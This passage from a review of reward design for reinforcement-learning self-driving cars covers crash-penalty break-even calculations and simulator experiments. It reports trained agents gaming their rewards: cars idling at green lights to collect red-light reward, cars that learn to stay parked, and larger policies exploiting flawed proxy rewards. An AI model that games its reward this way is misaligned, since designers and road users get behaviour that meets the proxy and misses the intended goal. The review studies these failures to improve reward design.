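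A reward that fails this check can still have an optimal policy that avoids crashing. Under the CARLA reward, a completed drive earns 1,003 points, twice as much as a halfway crash, so a car that can arrive safely scores highest by doing so. The fault matters when the car can't drive safely, for example in a snowstorm or with a failing sensor. Human drivers sometimes stay at home in severe weather, but under seven of these rewards, a car certain to crash halfway would still score higher by setting out than by staying put.

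### From a penalty to kilometres per crash

A reward can pass the parked-car check and still tolerate terrible driving. Suppose it pays only on arrival and gives nothing for partial progress. A halfway crash then scores below parking even if the crash penalty is a single point. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated an indifference point for the two rewards that passed. This is the probability of success, p, at which setting out has the same expected return as staying parked:

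G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the return of each drive, without discounting.

If a 10 km trip earns 100 points, spread evenly along the way, and a crash carries a penalty of 1,050, then a crash halfway scores 50 − 1,050 = −1,000 points. Parking scores 0. If p is the probability of completing the trip, driving and parking score the same on average when 100p − 1,000(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 10/11, or ten successful trips for every crash. Those ten trips cover 100 km and the failed one covers 5 km, so the break-even rate is one crash per 105 km. A car that crashes less often than this scores higher by driving than by parking.

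The trip earns 10 points per kilometre, so the break-even distance in kilometres is the crash penalty divided by 10. For any reward that gives a fixed number of points per kilometre and nothing for parking, the break-even distance is the crash penalty divided by the points per kilometre.

| Crash penalty | Return from a halfway crash | Successful trips per crash at break-even | Break-even distance per crash |
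|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | none | a certain crash beats parking |
| 100 | −50 | 0.5 | 10 km |
| 1,050 | −1,000 | 10 | 105 km |
| 20,000 | −19,950 | 199.5 | 2,000 km |
| 740,000 | −739,950 | 7,399.5 | 74,000 km |

Other reward terms also affect the break-even distance. With the crash penalty still at 1,050, a bonus of 100 points for arriving lowers the distance from 105 km to 55 km. Deducting 200 points from a car that stays parked, with no bonus, lowers it to about 32 km. A designer who adds either term to encourage driving also makes the reward more tolerant of crashes.

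One of the two rewards that passed was for crossing an intersection, a path of about 20 metres. It gives 1 point for getting across, deducts 10 for a collision and takes off a hundredth of a point every fifth of a second. Driving breaks even at about five successful crossings per crash, or one crash every 110 metres. The other reward was for LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system that drives slowly through crowds, and its collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed. Its break-even distance is 1.02 km. (The audit's appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, which can't produce this figure. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which does.)

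As a human benchmark, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. They multiplied the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group by 37, an estimate of how much a blood alcohol level at or above the legal limit raises the risk. Under all nine rewards, driving scored better than parking even for a car that crashed far more often than this teenager. The strictest reward, for LeTS-Drive, still favoured driving at 2,000 times the teenager's crash rate. The teenager would crash about once every 2,000 km, so the reward for the 10 km trip would need a crash penalty of about 20,000 to make parking score better for any car less safe than that. Holding the car to the standard of a sober driver of the same age would take a penalty of about 740,000.

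The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge. They assumed that the LeTS-Drive car hits something at its average speed of about 5 km/h, and many collisions at that speed would never be reported to the police. An intersection is also far more dangerous per metre than an ordinary road. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, which they don't hold to real-world standards. Still, these differences would have to account for a factor of 2,000 to explain the gap.

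A break-even distance marks the worst driving that still earns more than staying parked. It doesn't predict how often the trained car will crash, because a policy that crashes less earns more. The penalty also determines which smaller risks are worth taking. With a penalty of 1,050, a manoeuvre that gains one point raises the expected reward as long as it adds less than about a one in 1,000 chance of a crash. With a penalty of 20,000, the limit is about one in 20,000.

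Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the whole reward in money, which gives a principled way to choose the penalty. Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. If the 10 km trip is worth $20, each of its 100 points is worth 20 cents, and the penalty for a death should be 58 million points. Driving then breaks even at one death per 5.8 million km. Most collisions kill nobody, so no single penalty would be right for all of them. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend varying the penalty with the severity of the collision and who is hit, and adding a continuous penalty for risky situations such as a short time to collision.

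### A penalty that teaches the car to stay put

A designer who copied the 20,000 penalty from the table would probably get a car that doesn't move. Suppose that early in training the car crashes once every 5 km. It earns 10 points per kilometre but loses an average of 4,000 to crashes, so parking is the better choice at its current skill level. But once the car stops, it gets no more practice and may never learn to crash less often. With a penalty of 40, the average loss is only 8 points per kilometre, so the car keeps driving.

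Knox and colleagues acknowledge this argument against strict rewards, but reply that the penalty needed to discourage crashes without discouraging driving altogether depends on how well the car currently drives. If it has improved to one crash per 500 km, driving is worthwhile under any penalty below 5,000. The designer can therefore choose a true penalty that suits real roads, start training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the policy improves. Since the final reward is the true one, the optimal policy is the one the designer wanted.

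This answers the objection in principle, but only for the optimal policy. The learner may have acquired reckless habits while the crash penalty was low, and raising the penalty later doesn't guarantee that training will remove them. The audit includes no experiment on the method, and lists whether learning from a strict reward is practical among the questions for future work.

The designer must also time increases in the penalty carefully. In the 10 km example, the penalty must stay below ten times the number of kilometres the car drives per crash. If the designer raises it on a fixed timetable and the car learns more slowly than expected, the penalty will overshoot this limit and the car will stay parked. Waiting for evidence of improvement takes more driving at each stage, because crashes become rarer. At one crash per 2,000 km, observing even ten crashes takes 20,000 km of simulated driving.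 The average crash rate can also mislead. A car may be ready for a heavy penalty on open roads but not at roundabouts, and raising the penalty then teaches it to refuse any trip that includes a roundabout.

Knox and colleagues also mention starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. This looks like the simpler remedy, because the full penalty can apply from the start, and it has become common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes many systems that imitate human drivers or a rule-based expert before learning from reward. Others begin with easy traffic and add harder situations in stages.

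Some designers instead discourage the car from standing still. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use CARLA and lists 11 in which the episode ends if the car barely moves for a set time, often 30 to 60 seconds. On its own, this rule can backfire if the reward deducts a little for every second on the road, because a car that stands still ends the episode early and avoids the remaining deductions.

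*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 3.5 for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for a collision. If the idling penalty applied at each step, it would total 7 after two steps, more than the base collision penalty, so much depends on which stops count as unnecessary. One of the audited systems, from 2020, ended the episode for standing still only when the car was neither behind an obstacle nor waiting at a red light. Without such exemptions, an idling penalty recreates the problem of a car that scores better by hitting an obstacle than by waiting behind it.

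### Penalties on conduct that misfire

The lane-change penalty from the first section, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian, was only 0.01 points. In the same reward, the car earns 1 point every two seconds, minus the fraction by which it misses its desired speed. Changing lanes therefore loses as many points as being 1 per cent off that speed for two seconds, which would hardly affect whether a car stuck behind a lorry changes lanes. But the reward doesn't include distance from people, so if both lanes are equally fast, the penalty makes staying beside the pedestrian the optimal policy.

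Timing caused a worse mismatch in CIRL, a 2018 system. It deducts 100 points once for hitting a pedestrian, but 100 points ten times a second while the car is in the oncoming lane. Suppose a car at 60 km/h can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving into an empty oncoming lane for 1.2 seconds. It earns 60 points per step, so with CIRL's discount factor of 0.9 a long drive ahead is worth 600 points. The discounted lane penalties total about 718, so swerving is worth −118 overall. Hitting the pedestrian ends the episode at −100. On these figures the optimal policy hits the pedestrian, though the designers presumably meant the lane penalty to make the car safer.

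Proper penalties might cause the same trouble. For example, a penalty for fuel use discourages accelerating, which a car sometimes has to do to avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues reply that people actually want to save fuel, so giving up a little of it for something more valuable raises the total benefit. They argue that staying in lane has no such value of its own, so a car that maximises it at the expense of safety gains nothing. They add that a correctly weighted fuel penalty would be too small to affect collisions. This is persuasive, but it depends on the designer having the weights right, and the audit found that designers usually didn't.

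Eight of the ten publications studied closely rewarded or penalised conduct in this way. None separated these hints from the reward for the outcomes the designers wanted, and only three reported the return of their trained policies. If a car trained this way crashes often, readers can't easily tell whether the reward favoured crashing or training failed to find a better policy.

### Tuning until the car looks right

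All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, adjusted the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

This probably helps explain why the crash penalties were so low. When a car refuses to move, the designer sees an obvious failure and lowers the penalty, but a car that moves and occasionally crashes looks like progress. The resulting penalty is whatever got one learning algorithm to drive in one simulator after a certain amount of training, so it is a poor guide to how bad the designer thinks a crash is. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train the final version for longer than the trial versions. Someone may also use the same reward elsewhere later. In either case, a penalty that looked safe during tuning may fall on the wrong side of a threshold.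 The reward also biases comparisons between algorithms, because it favours the one that the designer used for tuning.

The audit found no blatant loopholes in the driving literature, such as cars that circle forever to collect progress points, and its authors think trial-and-error tuning may have removed them. They accept the practice in two cases: when the designer is adjusting hints kept separate from the true reward, and when watching the car has changed the designer's mind about what good driving is. They knew of no research on how such tuning affects the resulting policies.

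### Practice since the audit

The rewards in the audit are between six and nine years old, but designers still build rewards in much the same way. Li and colleagues report that weighted sums remain standard, that hand-set weights transfer poorly between driving tasks, and that a learner may favour whichever term has the largest numbers. They repeat the audit's advice to reward outcomes, and warn that hints combined with safety terms can leave a car following slow traffic indefinitely. Yet they consider hints effective and expect designers to keep using them until something better appears. Delavari and colleagues found that terms for collisions, speed and distance from the lane centre were among the most frequent in the CARLA papers.

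Some researchers still tune penalties by hand. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses 2 points for respecting traffic rules, 10 for unsafe behaviour and 50 for severe violations, which its designers chose after "empirical fine-tuning".

Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of checks on newer rewards, although the parked-car calculation takes only minutes. The urban driving reward from the first section, published in 2025, gives 25 points for finishing and deducts 10 for hitting another vehicle. If only those two terms count and parking scores zero, driving breaks even at two successful trips for every five crashes. The reward's other terms would shift that ratio, but the shift would have to be enormous to reach a human standard of safety.

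The method most similar to these checks tests a reward by computer before training. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) represents the reward as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and a program searches for any sequence of events that breaks a stated requirement. One requirement is that no other reward can make up for lost safety reward. This is stricter than an indifference point, which only sets how much other reward makes up for a given loss. An ordinary weighted sum fails the requirement whenever the possible gains elsewhere are large enough. When the program finds a violation, it returns the sequence that caused it, so the designer can correct the reward.

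Some newer designs drop the long list of weights. Li and colleagues describe CaRL, which mainly rewards the share of the route completed. It handles violations by ending the episode or multiplying the reward by a penalty factor, and this simpler reward made it easier to scale up training. If a collision only ended the episode, a car that crashed halfway would keep half the reward. Such a reward can still produce a good driver, because every crash forfeits the reward for the rest of the route, but a bad driver would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

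Another approach is to train one policy for many weightings. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask and colleagues (2026) draw most of the reward's coefficients at random and give them to the policy as inputs, as an earlier system called Gigaflow did. The coefficient for staying near the middle of the road, for example, varies a hundredfold. A designer could then change a coefficient and see how the driving changes without retraining the policy. Sisask and colleagues randomise the coefficients for a different purpose, to fill the simulator with varied drivers, and a designer who wanted a safe car would still have to choose the values.

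## What happened when driving simulators added or changed penalties?

A car may drive much better or much worse than you would expect from the break-even distance of the reward it was trained on. To learn how penalties affect driving, researchers have to train cars with different penalties and compare them. They usually do this in a simulator, where crashes hurt nobody and the same situation can be repeated thousands of times.

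### Cats to avoid and people to rescue

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Wu and Lin, tests a penalty that the designer does not have to write by hand. A simulated car drives faster than the surrounding traffic on a multi-lane road. At each step it moves one lane left or right, or goes straight. It loses 20 points for a collision and gains half a point for going straight. The wounded cats from the first section lie in some lanes, and the car loses no points for hitting one.

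Wu and Lin derived the missing penalty from examples of human driving. The procedure subtracted points when the car was more likely than people to take an action that people almost never take, and added points when it was less likely than people to take an action that they nearly always take. The amount grew with the distance between the car's policy and the human one, multiplied by a scale factor that served as the penalty weight.

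Over 150 training runs, cars with this correction hit far fewer cats than cars without it. The two groups did not differ significantly in collisions with other vehicles or in total reward. In a second task, elderly people with dementia were trapped in the traffic, and the car rescued them by driving to them. The corrected cars rescued many more people but earned slightly less reward for their driving. Wu and Lin think more collisions are unavoidable in this task than in the first, even for human drivers, but the correction made little difference to how often the car collided.

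Avoiding cats was easier because a car can usually miss a cat in several ways, while only one lane leads to a stranded person. When several options are good, a penalty can act as a tie-breaker, like the penalty for the lane next to the cycle path. The same paper includes a robot that crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk without stepping on babies. The robot has 48,620 shortest routes, so a penalty can rule out many of them without making the trip longer.

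The experiment shows that such a penalty can work, but not how reliably it works. Wu and Lin reported the best results they found across different scale factors, learning rates and discount factors, so a designer who picked one scale factor in advance might have done worse. They also generated the "human" examples by computer, using a rule that put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding collisions. Real drivers might disagree about that order, or hit a cat because they didn't see it.

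### From taking the road to giving way

Crosato, Wei and colleagues, in *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO*, varied a single number and trained a car at each setting. The number is an angle φ, which psychologists call social value orientation. It describes how much a person values other people's welfare relative to their own, from 0° for someone purely self-interested to 90° for someone purely altruistic. The reward at each step was

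total reward = cos φ × car's reward + sin φ × pedestrian's reward.

The car earned points for speed and another 30 for reaching a goal 30 metres ahead. It lost 30 for hitting the pedestrian, which also ended the episode. The pedestrian's reward was proportional to their walking speed while they crossed in front of the car. This bonus has a similar effect to a penalty, because a car that cuts in front of the pedestrian forgoes it.

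Only the ratio of the two weights, tan φ, affects which policy is best. Crosato and colleagues trained nine policies with φ from 0° to 80° and tested each on the same 100 encounters. As φ rose, the car tended to keep a larger minimum distance from the pedestrian, as intended, but the way it drove changed less evenly.

| Angle φ | Pedestrian's weight ÷ car's weight | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
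| 0° | 0 | took the road before the pedestrian could start to cross |
| 30° | 0.58 | first clear change in behaviour |
| 40° | 0.84 | gave way in one illustrated encounter but not in another |
| 50° | 1.19 | hesitated, and so did the pedestrian |
| 80° | 5.67 | drove slowly and gave way |

The flat stretch below 30° resembles the truck example, where tripling a small crash penalty changed nothing. At 50°, the car's acceleration swung back and forth, the simulated pedestrian stopped committing to a crossing, and each waited for the other, so the middle settings were not a smooth compromise between assertive and cautious driving. Average journey times rose with the angle up to about 60° and then fell, because the encounter ends sooner when the car clearly gives way than when it hesitates.

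At high angles the car also slowed down near pedestrians who did not intend to cross. This is mildly over-cautious, and the reward gives no credit for braking beside someone who stays on the pavement. However, nine out of ten pedestrians in training did cross, so braking early may have increased the average reward.

None of the nine policies, including the most selfish one, hit a pedestrian during testing. The 30-point penalty was apparently enough to prevent collisions in this simple setting, and the angle mainly affected who went first. Only one policy was trained per angle, so some of the unevenness, such as the car's hesitation at 50°, may come from the random seed.

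### Six changes of weight on a slippery road

Oversteer happens when a car's rear tyres lose grip and the car rotates more than the driver intended. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, trained a car to recover from this without hitting anything. In the IPG CarMaker simulator, the rear of the car gets a sideways kick on a slippery three-lane road, with up to two obstacles 30 to 70 metres ahead. The car earns 50 points if it keeps its sideways slip below one degree for five seconds, and loses 50 if it spins, leaves the road or hits an obstacle.

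Three further terms apply at every step, 20 times a second. The safety term is positive when the nearest obstacle or road edge ahead is more than 5 metres away and negative when it is closer. The progress term counts metres travelled along the original path. An auxiliary term rewards staying near the original lane, accelerating gently, limiting slip and turning the steering wheel slowly. Lee and Kong set the weights at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and the resulting policy succeeded in 81.8 per cent of 500 test drives. They then changed one weight at a time, retrained and tested each new policy on 100 drives.

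| Weight changed | New value | Success rate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (0.8) | 0.4 | 78% | −3.8 |
| Safety (0.8) | 1.2 | 65% | −16.8 |
| Progress (0.2) | 0.1 | 59% | −22.8 |
| Progress (0.2) | 0.3 | 73% | −8.8 |
| Auxiliary (0.2) | 0.1 | 38% | −43.8 |
| Auxiliary (0.2) | 0.3 | 66% | −15.8 |

Halving the safety weight made no clear difference, because a policy that succeeds 82 per cent of the time would often succeed in only 78 of 100 test drives. Raising the safety weight by half made the car fail almost twice as often. Lee and Kong suggest the car became too conservative to recover from the skid.

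This is consistent with the earlier proof that, for optimal policies, a higher weight never increases the harm it multiplies. Here the weight multiplies closeness to obstacles and road edges, while the 50 points for failure stay the same, so a car could keep further from obstacles on average and still spin more often. The trained policies also may not have been optimal.

The auxiliary weight has a large effect, despite being only 0.2, because it applies to the sum of four components, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. After weighting, the auxiliary term can add or subtract up to 0.8 points per step, the same as the safety term. The progress term adds only about 0.2 points per step at 70 km/h. Lee and Kong describe the safety term as having two-thirds of the total weight, which is true of the coefficients but not of the points the car can earn. One of the four auxiliary components also rewards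 low sideways slip, which the car needs for success, so halving the auxiliary weight removed much of the guidance on how to regain control.

Every change to the original weights in the table made the results worse. Part of that pattern was inevitable, because changing the weights could hardly have improved them. Lee and Kong judged 87 of the original policy's 91 failures physically unavoidable, because obstacles completely blocked the direction of the skid. Even a perfect driver would have scored only about 82.6 per cent on those 500 drives. Lee and Kong also don't report how many training runs they did for each new setting, and a single unlucky run could account for part of a drop.

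The training method mattered even more than the weights. Lee and Kong's method learns partly from human demonstrations and ignores any that look worse than the car's current driving. With the original reward, a standard method without demonstrations succeeded in 19.0 per cent of test drives, and one that imitated all the demonstrations as it learned succeeded in 34.6 per cent. The person who recorded the demonstrations succeeded about 15 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the standard method's result might have blamed the reward and changed its weights.

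### Cars that learned to stay put

A heavy crash penalty can teach a car to stay parked, as the previous section explained. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2025) observed the same outcome with a very light penalty in *DriveMind*. They compared their own reward with 14 others in the CARLA simulator, training each with three random seeds. Two of the 14 cars lost 1 point for a collision and received nothing otherwise. They differed only in which widely used algorithm trained them, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The cars averaged 0.37 and 0.43 km/h, covered 5 and 15 metres per episode, and never completed a route without a collision.

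The size of the penalty cannot explain this, because the reward included nothing positive to offset it. A perfect driver and a parked car both score exactly zero. Any driver with some chance of crashing scores less on average, so a beginner does best by stopping and gains nothing by moving again. Ending the episode after the car had spent 90 seconds below 1 km/h did not help, because the car had no future reward to lose.

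Another pair of rewards, LORD and LORD-Speed, gives a cleaner comparison. LORD uses a vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to subtract points when the scene resembles a description of a collision. LORD-Speed keeps this penalty and adds a reward for speed.

| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Routes finished without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only, SAC | 0.37 | 0% |
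| Collision penalty only, PPO | 0.43 | 0% |
| LORD | 0.17 | 0% |
| LORD-Speed | 18.9 | 67% |
| Chen-SAC | 21.4 | 8% |
| ASAP-RL-PPO | 1.25 | 0% |
| ChatScene-SAC | 17.7 | 73% |
| DriveMind | 19.4 | 97% |

Adding the speed reward got a stationary car to complete two-thirds of its routes safely, but it also raised the average speed at impact from 0.02 to 2.80 km/h. Chen-SAC gave speed too much weight relative to collisions. It receives up to 1 point per step for speed and loses 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset a crash. Its car was the fastest in the comparison and finished only 8 per cent of its routes without a collision.

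A positive reward was not always enough to get a car moving. ASAP-RL-PPO earned points for progress and overtaking but averaged only 1.25 km/h. ChatScene-SAC drove at 17.7 km/h with no reward for speed or progress. It received 0.1 points at every step and lost points for collisions and abrupt movements. The 90-second rule may explain why it kept moving, because a car that stands still for too long ends the episode and stops collecting its 0.1 points.

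Wasif and colleagues also removed parts of their reward to see what each contributed. One part multiplies four scores between 0 and 1, for speed, lane position, heading and stability, so a zero on any of them makes the whole product zero. Without this part, the car slowed to 0.58 km/h. They take this as evidence that the part is a critical safety veto. But this part also rewards speed, so the car may have slowed because it had less to gain by moving. Removing the veto while keeping the speed reward would show which explanation is right.

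All the rewards used DriveMind's network design and training settings, but some of the other rewards might have worked better with different settings.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) tested how much such settings matter. They began with Roach, a well-known CARLA system whose reward adds points for desirable speed, position and orientation, as defined by handwritten rules. At a red light, for instance, the desired speed is zero, so a stopped car receives the full speed reward.

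Some of their cars exploited this by waiting at green lights. CARLA's lights are often red for long periods and green only briefly, so a car that waits soon collects the red-light reward again. In many training runs the cars eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light, perhaps to catch the next red. The audit in the previous section found no blatant loopholes in published driving rewards, but this reward comes close to having one. Because a positive reward caused this freezing, lowering a penalty would not have cured it.

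Their alternative is the CaRL reward mentioned in the previous section. It pays only for completing the route, which is worth 100 points in total:

reward = route completed in this step × soft penalty factors − T

Each soft penalty factor is 1 while the car obeys the rule and falls below 1 while it doesn't. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, a car would earn half as much for every metre it drove above the speed limit. Collisions and other major violations end the episode. The final deduction, T, is 1 point for a collision or running a red light and zero otherwise.

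A soft penalty of this kind can shrink the reward for moving but can't turn it into a loss. If a beginner earns 0.2 points for a stretch of road but drives it badly, subtracting a penalty of 0.5 leaves −0.3 points, which makes parking better, while multiplying by a factor of 0.5 leaves 0.1 points, so driving is still better. Jaeger and colleagues add that factors for things a beginner can't avoid, such as uncomfortable braking, must stay above zero, because otherwise the car would earn nothing. They keep T small for the same reason.

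They then trained policies on both rewards with two mini-batch sizes. The mini-batch size is the number of recorded driving steps that training averages over before each adjustment to the policy. The score below is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every violation. Each figure is the average over five seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
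|---|---|---|
| Roach (added terms) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the smaller mini-batch, the added terms worked better, but with the larger one they were almost useless. In that case, the Roach car stayed still on many routes, where it earned high rewards for position and orientation. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that averaging over more steps reduces the random variation that otherwise helps a policy escape a poor solution. Neither reward had changed, so no one could have predicted the reversal from the rewards alone.

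Other settings had similar effects. Giving the original Roach system a learning rate 25 times higher cut its score from 22 to 2, but adopting a complete set of standard settings with that same learning rate raised it to 33. This casts some doubt on comparisons like the one in *DriveMind*, where a stationary car might reflect the training settings as much as the reward.

With 300 million training steps and a much larger mini-batch, CaRL scored 64, averaged over three seeds that differed by about 2 points. It had far fewer collisions than Roach. The benchmark's collision measure was 0.01 for pedestrians and 0.36 for vehicles, compared with 0.45 and 2.42 for Roach. The extra training explains part of that gap, since Roach had only 10 million steps. A conventional planner with handwritten rules scored 73 with no pedestrian collisions, but it had advance information about which hazards would appear.

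Because T is only 1 point, a reward of this kind favours driving over parking even for a bad driver, as long as the car can cover more than 1 per cent of the route (10 to 20 metres on these test routes) before it crashes. Yet the trained car crashed less than the other reinforcement learning systems it was compared with.

In this comparison, CaRL trained on nearly the same measure used to test it, because both the reward and the test score multiply route completion by penalties. That may be sensible if the score captures good driving, but the score counts some doubtful cases against the car, such as when another vehicle hits it from behind.

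### Counting other people's risk

The penalties so far mostly concern crashes and driving style. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, want the car to consider the risk it imposes on everyone nearby, even when nothing goes wrong. Their system, EthicAR, chooses a target speed, a target sideways position and how long to take to reach them. Conventional software then plans a smooth path and steers the car along it.

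For each planned path, the system estimates the probability of a collision with surrounding road users and the severity of the harm it would cause them. It combines these estimates into an ethical risk cost. If it multiplied them, as the usual definition of risk does, a 1 per cent chance of an injury with severity 0.8 would add 0.008 to the cost. A car that often passes close to cyclists can therefore build up a large cost without touching one, so the learner gets feedback much more often than it would from a penalty for actual crashes.

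The system estimates collision risk in two stages. It first draws a box around the car and around each other road user and checks whether any boxes overlap along their expected paths. It calculates a collision probability only if they do, which saves computing time, and bases it on the uncertainty in the other road user's predicted position. But if the boxes fit tightly, the system may skip the second stage when the car passes within a hand's breadth of a cyclist, although a small wobble by the cyclist would cause a collision. The clearance the car learns to leave could therefore depend on how large the designer makes the boxes.

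Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so EthicAR stores its experiences and replays the risky ones more often during training. This is another way to change a penalty's influence without changing its size. But unless the procedure corrects for the repetition, replaying the few times a manoeuvre went wrong will make the learner overestimate how dangerous that manoeuvre is.

Li and Okhrin trained and tested the system on recorded traffic that included pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. They report that it lowered ethical risk compared with their baselines while maintaining driving performance. But total risk can fall while some people become less safe. If the risks are simply added together, cutting a driver's risk by 0.02 and raising a cyclist's by 0.01 counts as an improvement. A designer who cares about vulnerable road users would want to see each group's risk separately.

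They set a limit on the expected risk cost and let the training procedure adjust its weight, rather than fixing the weight in advance. The weight rises while the expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The result of the parked-car check therefore depends on the current weight. Under the urban driving reward from the earlier sections, driving breaks even at two successful trips for every five crashes. If each crash also adds 1 unit of risk cost and the weight has risen to 40, a crash loses 50 points instead of 10, and driving breaks even at two successful trips per crash. At a weight of 2,490, it takes 100 successful trips per crash. If the car later stays well under the limit, the weight can fall back towards zero, which moves the break-even point back towards two successful trips for every five crashes.

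### A penalty meant to rule an act out

*The Ethical Decision Head*, introduced in the first section, relies on a fixed 100-point penalty to stop a car from deliberately driving through a pedestrian. A strong version of its claim is that the penalty prevents this however the designer weights the ethical terms.

That version fails at once for a weight of zero, and the term is switched off by default. With a weight of 0.1 the deduction is 10 points, which a modest gain elsewhere can outweigh. In general, a penalty of 100 deters an act only if

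weight × probability of the penalty × 100 > what the car gains by the act.

As in the first section's overtaking example, the effect of a penalty depends on the probability of incurring it. If the car gains 3 points by squeezing past a pedestrian with a 2 per cent chance of hitting them, the expected penalty is only 2 points even at full weight, so the optimal policy squeezes past every time. A penalty of 1,000 would prevent this, but it wouldn't prevent the same manoeuvre with a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting someone.

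The designer can avoid some of this by penalising the decision to swerve towards a person, whether or not the car hits them. The car then loses 100 points each time the software detects such a decision. If the software detects nine in ten, the expected penalty is still 90 points. With a weight of 1, and if nothing else in the reward could ever gain the car 90 points, the optimal policy would never swerve towards a person. So the claim can hold for a particular set of rewards and weights, but the designer has to check it again whenever either changes.

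### From the simulator to the road

The results above depend partly on how the simulated road users behave. Crosato and colleagues' pedestrian follows a mathematical model of walking, so the standoff at 50° reflects that model as well as the car's behavior, and a bolder pedestrian might have crossed.

One of Jaeger and colleagues' comparisons gives an idea of the size of this effect. They also used nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic, and replayed the human driver's path from each recording. The human's drive scored 98.8 out of 100 for avoiding collisions when the other vehicles also followed their recorded paths, but 85.6 when a simple car-following rule controlled them. The score fell because the simulated vehicles no longer did what the human had been responding to. A penalty that appears to cause a few extra collisions in one version of the simulator could appear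 harmless in the other.

Simulators can also give the car information it wouldn't have on the road. Jaeger and colleagues supplied the true positions of the surrounding traffic instead of camera images. EthicAR predicts vehicles' movements with a neural network, but for pedestrians and cyclists it uses their actual future paths, with some random error added. A car on a real street wouldn't know those paths, so its estimates of risk to the most vulnerable people would probably be less accurate than in the experiment.

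A trained car's performance also depends on the simulator's physics. When Lee and Kong reduced the road's grip by a fifth without retraining their car, its success rate fell from 81.8 to 37 per cent, about the same rate as when they halved the auxiliary weight. Making the car a fifth heavier lowered the rate to 74 per cent. Li and colleagues note that learning by trial and error requires a highly realistic training environment. A designer who tunes a penalty on one road surface has little assurance that it will work on another.

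Crashes are too rare for most of these tests to measure well. A policy that hit a pedestrian in 3 per cent of encounters would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing Crosato and colleagues' 100 test encounters without a collision. The CARLA benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues used has 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, so nine passes cover at most about 650 kilometres. A sober teenage driver crashes about once per 74,000 kilometres, according to the estimate in the previous section. A car would have to drive about 220,000 kilometres without a crash to show with reasonable confidence that it crashes no more often than that. The benchmark deliberately puts 5 to 21 dangerous situations on each route, which makes differences between policies easier to see but makes the crash rate a poor guide to ordinary driving.

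Training the same system with different random seeds can also produce very different scores. Jaeger and colleagues trained five copies of the original Roach system, and their scores averaged 22 with a standard deviation of 14. With that much variation, someone who compared one training run before a penalty change with one after it could easily see a large effect where there was none, or miss a real one.

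None of these experiments put a trained car on a public road, which Jaeger and colleagues leave to future work. Wasif and colleagues applied their reward to 10,000 frames from real dashboard cameras, and the share with a negative score rose from 12.0 to 22.6 per cent. This tested whether the reward gives similar scores to real scenes, but it didn't involve any driving. Lee and Kong came closest to a physical test by connecting their policy to a real steering wheel and motor while simulating the rest of the car. The policy succeeded in 78.2 per cent of 500 drives, 3.6 percentage points less than in software alone.

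## Do more capable learners respond less predictably?

A designer who has found a penalty that works will often keep the reward and improve the learner, by enlarging its network or training it for longer. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied such improvements in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained policies on nine proxy rewards, each with a deliberate flaw, then scored the policies on the reward they wanted, called the true reward. For each proxy, they varied the size of the network, and the largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many adjustable values as the smallest, depending on the environment.

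The experiments used four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, the policy drives some of the vehicles and a model of human driving controls the rest. In the pandemic environment, the policy tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules. In the glucose environment, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies.

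| Environment | How the proxy differed from the true reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalty on acceleration too small | no | |
| Traffic | penalty on lane changes too small | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed in place of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near the merge | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | penalty on illness too small | no | |
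| Pandemic | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | penalty on jerky movement too small | no | |
| Riverraid | survival and a penalty on shooting in place of the game score | no | |
| Glucose | health risk in place of the cost of treatment | yes | no |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly, but the kind of flaw mattered a good deal. Four proxies had the right terms but gave one too little weight, and of these, only the one with too small a penalty on lane changes lowered the true reward. The other five measured the wrong thing or left something out, and four of them lowered it. This is more encouraging for someone tuning a penalty weight than the overall count suggests, although we can't tell from nine hand-picked flaws how common either outcome is.

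### The car that stops on the ramp

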